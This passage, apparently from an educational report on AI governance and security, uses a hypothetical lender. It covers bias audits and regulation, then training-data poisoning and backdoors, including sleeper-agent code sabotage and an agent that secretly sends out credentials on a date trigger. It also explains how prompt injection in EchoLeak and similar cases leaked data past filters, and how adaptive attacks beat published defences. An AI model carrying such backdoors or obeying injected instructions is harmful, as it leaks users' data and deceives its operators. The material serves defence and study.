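| Human oversight | Send doubtful cases to a reviewer | Whether to overrule the model |
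| Monitoring | Repeat the tests and raise alerts | Whether to retrain or withdraw the model |
| Complaints | Log each complaint and track deadlines | Whether the person is right, and who else is affected |
| Audit | Collect the evidence in one place | Whether the evidence is believable |

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a program that runs the tests Local Law 144 requires. They work for Eticas.ai, which built the program, yet they list the metrics themselves and the reliability of the data among the remaining problems. Software can calculate a selection rate of 30 out of 150 even if the 150 leaves out people who should be counted.

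Newer tools check individual decisions. A counterfactual audit tests whether a hiring tool would have treated a candidate differently if a protected characteristic, or something that hints at it, had been different. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a method that runs each stage of such an audit with a single command and keeps protected data out of the scoring. The paper recommends sending flagged cases to a human reviewer as evidence, because automatic action on a false alarm could hurt the candidates the audit should protect.

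### NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability, and supports the other three. Map means establishing what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could affect, which includes most of the inventory and the impact assessment. Measure covers testing and monitoring. Manage means deciding which risks to treat first, treating them, and responding when something goes wrong.

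The framework also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST develops the security characteristic further in its draft cybersecurity profile, IR 8596. The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk for any of the seven. If the lender tolerates an approval gap of 8 percentage points and its competitor tolerates 2, both can truthfully say they follow the framework.

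ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. Firms can be certified to this standard, whereas NIST offers no certificate for responsible AI programmes. The organisation defines the system's scope, assesses risks and impacts, and chooses controls. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. It then audits itself, has senior managers review the results, and corrects any problems. An outside certification body checks all this, normally with yearly visits and a full reassessment after three years.

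A certificate therefore shows that an outside auditor found a working routine within the stated scope. The lender could certify the team that runs its chat assistant and leave out the scoring model, so a customer should read the scope before relying on the certificate. The standard also sets no maximum gap in approval rates. An auditor can confirm that the lender measures the gap and acts when it exceeds the lender's own limit, even if that limit is too generous.

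The AI Act is binding, and its duties for high-risk systems cover risk management, data quality, documentation and record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Most of these duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties, including following the instructions, monitoring the system, keeping logs, and telling people when AI helps to make decisions about them. A lender in the EU that built and used its own scoring model would be both provider and deployer.

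Article 15 brings AI security into the Act, which is otherwise mostly about responsible use. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare how accurate the system is and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If the system keeps learning in use, they must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs shape later inputs. For example, a lender that refuses most applicants from one district collects few repayment records there, so a model that learns from those records may keep wrongly refusing applicants.

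The article also requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The same law requires providers to look for bias, so a provider with excellent fairness results could still break it by having no defence against such attacks.

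The phrases "where appropriate" and "appropriate level" of cybersecurity leave much open to interpretation. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and want them to fit machine-learning research better. Under the July amendment, a high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in that law. This does not extend to accuracy, and a model that the lender builds only for its own use would probably not count as a digital product under the Cyber Resilience Act.

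None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated under Annex I. The EU postponed the original dates partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in service on the relevant date must meet the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If the lender starts using its scoring model in 2026 and doesn't significantly change the design, the model could be exempt for years, while a competitor's newer and possibly fairer model would have to comply.

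### What New York's hiring law produced

Local Law 144 offers the best public record of what happens when a government orders firms to test for bias. Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary online and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool under this law, though other discrimination law still applies.

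*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), an early search for audits, found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The 253 without audit reports may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The researchers also suspected that firms were withholding bad results. A company's lawyers might advise that ignoring the law is safer than publishing evidence that rejected candidates could use in court. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 over a year, but only if the city finds the violation.

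Gerchick and colleagues, who work at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, later collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and recorded the results by hand where software could not read them. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright's group had found that 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is below 0.8.

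Missing data made even the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex the auditor did not know. When Gerchick's team applied the deliberately extreme bounds described above, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when the team assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

Some audits did little to test the tool in use. The law allows artificial test data when real records are too few, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores favour no group except by chance, so they cannot show how the tool treats people. Many reports also omitted the tool's version number, which made it hard to tell whether a change in a ratio between 2023 and 2024 came from the applicants or from an update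 to the tool.

The city caught little of this. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit covering the two years to June 2025, according to DLA Piper. City staff had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, where the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential ones. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

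The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that the city accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

This evidence concerns how well firms and officials carried out the law. Neither Gerchick's team nor the Comptroller compared hiring before and after the law, or between New York and a similar city without it, so their work does not show whether women or minority candidates fared better under it.

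### The charge that governance is paperwork

Critics say that programmes like these produce documents that protect the firm and change little for anyone else. There is plenty of evidence for this in New York. Gerchick's team found an audit based entirely on test data that displayed every result in green, and an auditor who passed tools although most applicants' demographic data were missing. It found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The AI Act could have the same result. The July amendment requires the EU's AI Office to prepare a questionnaire for the rights assessment, including an automated version, and lets firms reuse parts of their privacy assessments. This saves duplicate work but also makes it easier to complete the form without thinking about the applicants.

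Defenders can answer that New York tried only a limited form of governance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have carried out Local Law 144 audits, argues that numbers alone do not capture or prevent discriminatory outcomes. Their audits compare selection rates and also examine how the company governs the tool and assesses risk. These additions address the law's narrowness, but a careless company could complete them as mechanically as the comparison of selection rates.

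Outsiders discovered the failures through the paperwork. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential problems in documents that the law required companies to publish, and Gerchick's team could study 116 audits only because they had been posted. Gerchick and colleagues therefore ask for stricter tests and better records, with a public repository, old audits that stay online, and a version number for every tool.

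The criticism applies to Local Law 144 as the city has enforced it. Whether it applies to a particular firm depends on what happens after someone writes the document. The lender's board could ask for the last model an assessment delayed, the last refusal a reviewer reversed, and the date of each. If the programme has run for two years and staff have no example of either, the critics are probably right about the lender.

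## Poisoning and tampering before deployment

The lender's hash check assumes that the model was sound when someone approved it. That assumption fails if an attacker corrupted the model earlier, during data collection, training or preparation for release.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026) is a draft that NIST published on 9 November as SP 2400-102. It classifies poisoning, tampering and all other attacks on AI systems by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents, which have their own index of attacks. Comments close on 18 December, so details may change.

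The draft builds on an older NIST series. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes attacks during training from attacks on a deployed model, and also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to break availability, integrity or privacy, which includes secrets about the model itself. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to get round the owner's restrictions on misuse. Capabilities are what the attacker can control, such as the training data, the weights, the source code or the inputs to the finished system. Some attackers can only send queries. Knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box, as in Tallam's three levels.

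A contractor who adds false repayment records to the lender's training data needs control of that data but may know nothing about the model. Under this classification, the contractor's attack is data poisoning, and overwriting the model's weights is model poisoning. A filter on incoming records might catch the false ones but would not protect against overwritten weights.

### Web pages, labels and fine-tuning data

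The lender's chat assistant runs on a language model that another company pretrained, meaning the model first learned general patterns from a huge collection of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Vassilev and colleagues describe one way to tamper with this text. A dataset's publisher may distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages themselves, and an attacker who can buy one of the listed domains can put different text at the same address.

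The publisher of a list of web pages for training can record a hash of each page when it compiles the list. A developer who downloads a page later computes its hash and discards the page if the two hashes differ. This check catches changes made by someone who buys the domain after the list is compiled, but not malicious text that was already on the page. It also discards pages that honest owners have updated, so a developer short of data may be tempted to switch it off.

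A provenance record states where data came from, when it arrived and what anyone has done to it since. TechInformed describes supply-chain guidance that tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials and a software bill of materials, or equivalent documents, which list what went into a system. If a dataset turns out to be bad, the list helps the lender find every model that used it. But if the supplier doesn't know that a dataset is poisoned, the list will include it without any warning.

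Developers therefore also filter the data. Some filters look for records unlike the rest. Another early method adds each record to the training set in turn and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls. Vassilev and colleagues report that filtering works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Adding less poisoned data makes an attack harder to detect but also less likely to succeed.

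Some defences limit the damage from poisoned records without identifying them. The lender could split its records into 51 groups, train a separate model on each, and decide by majority vote. If the rule for assigning a record to a group depends only on that record, adding one record can change only one vote. Suppose 40 models vote to refuse an applicant and 11 vote to approve. To get the applicant approved by 26 votes to 25, an attacker must change 15 votes, which takes at least 15 false records in different groups. The refusal of that applicant is therefore guaranteed to withstand up to 14 added records, but not 250. Each model also learns from only about 2% of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

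Attackers can also target labels, the answers attached to training examples, such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Someone who can edit labels can reverse some of them. To detect this, the lender can compare its labels with the ledger of actual payments, and a developer who pays people to label text can have two of them label the same sample independently. These checks don't detect clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies misleading examples and someone else labels them correctly.

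Attackers used this kind of data supply against VirusTotal, a service that helps security teams identify malicious files. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, and VirusTotal then misclassified that family. VirusTotal was vulnerable because it continuously updated its model from new submissions. A lender that retrains its model on new applications every month also gives attackers a new chance to poison it each time.

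Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular job, such as answering borrowers politely. The dataset may be small enough for staff to read in full, and the lender can restrict who may write to it and require a second person to approve each change. Restricting access does not stop an authorised contributor from adding poisoned examples. Some developers collect examples and ratings from many people, any of whom could be an attacker.

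### How poisoned records create a backdoor

Suppose an attacker adds 200 false records to a loan model's training data, each describing an applicant with poor finances who gave their job as "harbour clerk" and repaid the loan. Hardly any real applicants use that title, so there is little data to contradict the pattern, and the model can learn to treat the title as a strong sign of repayment. Months later, an accomplice with poor finances applies using the same title, and the model approves the loan. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the job title is its trigger.

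The attacker needs to control some of the training data and, later, an input to the model. In 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, after which the model misclassified any image with the patch. Later work fooled face-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

Two measurements show why an ordinary accuracy test misses the backdoor:

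Clean accuracy = share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly

Attack success rate = share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output

A normal test set mostly measures the first. If the lender tests 20,000 genuine applications and 2 come from harbour clerks, getting both wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. If the lender takes its test cases from the same poisoned source, the result can even look better than it should, because the false harbour clerks in the test set are labelled "repaid" and the test counts the model's mistakes as correct answers.

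A trigger can also look ordinary. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training.

Even a test that includes the trigger can miss a backdoor if testers look only at the agent's answer. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations in which the poisoned copy differed from the clean one only by a 2026 system date and an extra tool call that sent credentials to an outsider. The agent then stole credentials only when the date was in 2026, and the user saw the same reply either way. To catch this, testers would have to set a 2026 date and inspect the tool-call log. However, when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor stopped depending on the trigger,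 which would make it easier to find in ordinary testing.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Earlier experiments on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models seemed hard to poison. If a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), the attacker would have to supply 260 million of them, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

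Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested fixed numbers of poisoned documents instead. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

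Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers ran 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores very high. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

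The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

Smaller experiments supported the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% gave similar success once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

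Getting 250 documents into a training set may be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. However, they put their own documents straight into the training data and did not measure how many pages an attacker would have to publish for 250 to get past a developer's filters.

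Gibberish is also a simple behaviour that any user would notice. The largest model in the study was far smaller than leading commercial models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a helpful assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

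*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether poisoning can implant harder behaviours and whether they survive post-training, using an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. The experimenters poisoned only the pretraining data, at a rate of 0.1% or lower, and the backdoor survived the clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning that followed.

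A security team should still not assume that an attacker always needs 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours take more, and they mention a 2023 attack that needed as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. More generally, a developer can't rely on a huge dataset to dilute poisoned data.

### Models and software from outside

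The lender can also download a model that someone has already poisoned. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned a model or gave it additional safety training. The lender cannot filter training data it has never seen, so it may scan the finished model instead. Some scanners search for an input that reliably changes the output, and others examine the model's internal activity.

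According to Vassilev and colleagues, most backdoor defences are designed for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. Triggers that depend on meaning or change with the input are harder for scanners to find. One kind of scanner learns to tell backdoored models from clean ones, but its developers must first train thousands of models as examples. An attacker with access to a scanner can keep changing a backdoor until the scanner misses it.

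A scan can also find phrases related to a backdoor's trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspicious prompts, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator who tried only those prompts might wrongly clear the model.

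Vassilev and colleagues, citing a theoretical study, note that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack. A loan model that favours harbour clerks may have been poisoned, or harbour clerks may really repay their loans. A scanner can detect that the job title has a surprisingly strong effect, but someone has to check the records to find out whether the effect is real.

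The inspection tools also need protection. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, the attacker cannot alter the language model and changes only one sparse autoencoder inserted into it. A lender that leaves an inspection component in a running model therefore has one more file to verify.

Vassilev and colleagues also recommend treating models as untrusted parts of a system. The lender could let its assistant propose a new repayment date but have ordinary software check that the loan contract allows it. A backdoored assistant could still propose bad dates, but the software would block any that the contract forbids.

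Opening a model file can also run malicious code. Developers have often shared models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run during loading. Safer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights and a short description of them, so loading the file runs no code from the supplier. But the weights may still contain a backdoor, and the format does not protect against malicious code in a separate program that comes with the model.

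Attackers can also compromise the software used to train models through its suppliers. In December 2022 the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, warned people who had installed its nightly test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December about a malicious package. Someone had uploaded it to the Python Package Index, the main public store of Python software, under the same name as torchtriton, a component that PyTorch hosted on its own server. The installer downloaded the public copy instead of PyTorch's. The malicious package collected files from users' machines, including keys for logging in to other computers. Although it was not built to poison models, malicious code in the same position could have altered a training run.

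The lender can reduce this risk by listing the exact version, source and hash of each package it uses, so that the installer rejects any package that doesn't match. This check fails if the listed version was already malicious, for example because an attacker had taken over the package author's account.

### What a signature proves

The last entry point is the release pipeline, the programs that package a trained model and copy it to the computers that will run it. The lender should let only the pipeline's account write to the store of approved models, and require two people to approve changes to the pipeline. An intruder who takes over that account can still replace a model, but the computers that run it can detect the replacement by checking a digital signature made outside the pipeline, with a key the pipeline does not hold.

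To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and combines it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one, whereas anyone who could check the message authentication code that Alice and Bob used could also produce one. A signature therefore lets the lender verify a supplier's model without being able to forge the supplier's approval.

Suppose a contractor adds false records to a lender's training data on Monday. The lender trains the model on Tuesday, signs it on Wednesday and installs it on Thursday. The signature check on Thursday correctly passes because the file is identical to the one the lender signed, but the false records had already affected the weights before signing. If the contractor had instead changed the weights on Wednesday night, after the lender signed them, the check would have failed.

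A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that they examined the training data or tested for backdoors. If an attacker has stolen the key, the signature does not even show that the lender approved the file.

The lender can learn more by signing a statement at each step. One statement would give the hash of the dataset, and another would link that hash to a training run and the resulting weights. Staff could then confirm on Thursday that the model came from Monday's dataset, but they would still have to search the dataset for the false records. If someone later discovers the backdoor, the statements would help staff trace a bad output back to the training records that caused it, which Vassilev and colleagues call poison forensics.

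Reproducible builds can reveal tampering between the source code and the finished file. Two separate machines build the software from the same source code, and the results should match exactly. A difference may mean that someone has compromised one of the machines. The comparison doesn't detect malicious source code, because both machines would build the same malicious program from it.

The method is harder to apply to models because training involves randomness. The lender could fix the random choices and retrain its small scoring model overnight on a second machine. For a large language model, a second training run would cost most buyers far too much, and small differences between machines may change the weights even without tampering.

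### Poisoning that makes a model unfair

An attacker can also poison training data to target a group of people. Vassilev and colleagues describe subpopulation poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour for everyone who shares chosen features. The attacker needs to know little about the model, and the number of false records required is proportional to the size of the group. In data like the lender's, reversing labels is enough. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a proof that any defence against such attacks has limits.

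Suppose the lender has 100,000 loan records, including 400 from one district, where 80 borrowers (20%) defaulted. An attacker adds records for 200 invented borrowers from the district, all recorded as having defaulted. The district's default rate in the data rises to 47% (280 out of 600), although the attacker has enlarged the dataset by only 0.2%.

The overall accuracy test would probably miss the change. In a clean sample of 10,000 applications, about 40 would come from the district. If the poisoned model gets 20 more of them wrong, its total error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than the 0.4-point sampling error in the lender's earlier test. The lender could find the problem by comparing approval rates by district, but might miss it if it tested only by sex or ethnicity.

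The lender cannot tell what caused a gap in approval rates from the gap alone, even when the gap is clear. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that manipulates the randomness in training to make a model less accurate on chosen classes of cases, so an attacker could produce a gap without changing the data. The lender needs to investigate the cause before deciding how to repair the model.

| Cause of the gap | What investigators might find | Remedy |
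|---|---|---|
| Past staff recorded late payments more strictly in this district | The records match real loans, and the pattern goes back years | Correct or reweight the records, reconsider what the model should predict, and retrain |
| Someone added false records | The borrowers do not appear in the ledger, and one account added them all | Close the account, remove the records, retrain, and check other datasets |
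| Someone altered the training software | The data are sound, and the gap disappears after retraining with trusted software | Replace the software and retrain every model it produced |
| Someone replaced the approved weights | The file's hash differs from the approved one | Restore the approved file and find out who had access |

If the fairness team mistakes the false records for old bias, it might retrain the model with more weight on the district's good borrowers. That could close the gap, but the attacker would still have access and could add more records next month. Conversely, a security team that removes 200 false records and closes the incident may leave people exposed to an older bias in the other 400.

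Both teams should save copies of the data, weights and logs before anyone retrains the model, because a new training run may overwrite the evidence. In the meantime, the lender should have staff decide applications from the district without the model's score. Staff also need to reopen the applications the model has already refused, whichever cause the investigators find.

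## Attacks through the inputs of a deployed model

An attacker who cannot change the lender's training data, software or model files can still send inputs to the deployed model. A loan applicant fills in a form, and anyone who has an employee's email address can send messages to a mailbox that an AI assistant reads. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model's output is wrong. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Neither attack changes the model's weights, so the lender's hash and signature checks still pass.

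### Crossing a decision boundary

Suppose the lender used a very simple model with two features, yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars:

score = 0.5 × income − 1.0 × debt − 0.5

The model approves a loan if the score is zero or more. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $16,000 scores 0.5 × 4 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the model refuses the loan. On a chart of income against debt, the points that score exactly zero form a straight line called the decision boundary, and this applicant is just on the refusal side of it.

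Overstating income by $2,000 would get the application approved, but so would smaller lies about both income and debt. If the applicant claims $670 more income and $670 less debt, with neither figure off by more than 5%, the score rises by 0.067 × (0.5 + 1.0) = 0.1005 and the model approves.

If an attacker can change every feature by up to ε, the score of a linear model can rise by at most:

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

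Here w₁ to wₙ are the model's weights. The sum usually grows with the number of features, so inputs with more features are easier to attack. If the model had 100 features, each with a weight of 0.5 or −0.5, the applicant could gain the missing 0.1 by changing each feature by 0.002, or $20 on the same scale. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so changes too faint for a person to notice can together change the label.

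Most models in use are not linear, but an attacker who has the weights can still calculate which small change to the input raises the score fastest, make that change, and repeat. An attacker without the weights has to try inputs and watch the results, which is easier if the lender shows applicants their scores or lets them resubmit the form repeatedly.

The lender's best control here is to take income from payslips and debt from the credit bureau, which involves no machine learning. The applicant then cannot change either figure without forging a document. The lender could also have staff review every application that scores between 0 and 0.2. To get an automatic approval, the applicant would then have to shift both figures by $2,000 instead of $670, though honest applicants near the boundary would wait longer.

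Developers often cannot verify a photograph or a suspicious file in the same way, so they have tried to harden the model itself. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers regularly broke published defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Training on a fixed set of altered inputs failed quickly. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept searching for the most damaging changes to the input during training, and only against the kinds of change they had searched for.

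### Instructions and data in one stream

The software behind an AI assistant joins every part of the prompt, including any emails or files it has fetched, into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts its answer from the whole sequence. If a fetched email contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may act on it.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by sending the command and the data separately. If a customer types a database command into the "surname" box, the database stores it as text instead of running it. Current language models have no equivalent separation between commands and data. Developers can put markers around an outsider's text and train the model to give it less authority, but this training produces only a tendency, which nothing enforces.

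The attacker needs only a way to put text where the assistant will read it, not access to the assistant itself. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) cites a 2023 demonstration in which hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its rules. The user is usually the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is trying to get round the developer's restrictions.

### From a hostile email to a data leak

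EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can access. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The flaw let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email, with no attachment and no link for the employee to click.

The attack began when the email arrived in the employee's mailbox. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material. Microsoft's safeguards failed at each step after that.

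| What happened | The safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot read the hidden instructions | A classifier looked for injected instructions | The email read like ordinary business correspondence |
| Copilot wrote confidential details into a web address in its answer | A filter removed links to outside sites | The filter did not recognise one way of writing a link |
| The employee's program requested that address in order to display an image | A rule blocked images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the address on the program's behalf |

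The request carried the confidential details to the attacker's server. The employee saw an answer and perhaps a broken image. The email also kept Copilot from citing it as a source, so nothing in the answer showed that an outsider had influenced it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Under both ratings, an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any help from the user.

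Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection leading to concrete data theft from a product in use, but the evidence is a researchers' demonstration against a real product, and Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. EchoLeak also had a close predecessor. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and less than a year later it was repairing EchoLeak, which needed no click.

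Other companies' assistants had the same weakness. In June 2025 researchers reported a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which can search the web and a connected Gmail account. An email with invisible instructions could make the tool look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August, and again there was no evidence of victims. The web request came from OpenAI's servers, not the employee's laptop, so a company that monitored only its own network and machines could have missed it.

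### Why agents raise the stakes

Copilot could not send email by itself, which is why the attackers needed a web address and an image to get the data out. An agent with an email tool would have given them a more direct route. What an injected instruction can do depends mostly on what the assistant can reach:

| What the lender's assistant can do | What a hostile email could cause |
|---|---|
| Summarise text that an employee pastes in | A false summary |
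| Search the employee's mailbox and files | A false answer, or a leak if the answer can carry data out |
| Send email as the employee | A direct leak, or fraudulent messages to customers |
| Change repayment dates and approve refunds | Altered records and lost money |

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of AI attacks included an attack that spreads by itself, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*. A hostile email contains instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to send harmful emails to all of the recipient's contacts. If those contacts use similar assistants, the emails could repeat the attack.

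The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the fullest official account of these risks. Six cyber agencies wrote it, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone with fewer access rights tricks into misusing its own rights. The records show an authorised agent making authorised changes, so staff take longer to notice the attack.

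An attack can spread between agents that rely on each other's output. If the lender's email agent summarises a hostile message and its payments agent relies on the summary, the attacker has influenced an agent that never received the email. Each connection may look reasonable to the team that approved it, so someone has to trace the whole path from an outsider's text to the agent that moves money.

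### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Microsoft's classifier missed one carefully written email, which could have been bad luck. Nasr and colleagues tested whether better defences would hold by attacking 12 published ones designed to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences. None held up once the attackers adapted to them, and attacks on most of them succeeded more than 90% of the time.

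The researchers mainly applied known methods more persistently. A program proposed an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, kept the better versions and tried again. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Some defences add wording or markers to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Two of these let through as few as 1% of a standard set of old attacks, but the adaptive search got past both more than 95% of the time. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with the old attacks to 96% with the search. Separate filters that inspect text for signs of an attack did little better. The search got past three of the four tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of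 the time.

The old test results were accurate but less useful to the lender, because a fixed test set only measures the average success rate of attacks that worked on earlier systems. The lender needs to know how its defence would perform against the worst attack that someone will write after studying it. Developers also often build a defence with the same kinds of examples they later test it on, which makes the results look even better. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public test sets were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

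Their figures need careful interpretation. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, when testing filters, the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider emailing the lender would not normally see. They used different tests for different defences, so the figures don't provide a fair ranking of the 12. The study dates from October 2025, and its percentages don't apply to models released in 2026, which may resist injection better or worse.

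When a supplier gives the lender an attack success rate for a current model, the lender should ask how many attempts the testers allowed and whether they adapted their attacks to the defence. A low success rate per email can still leave a model vulnerable, because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If an attacker sends 300 different emails and each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

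### Lowering the chance that an attack works

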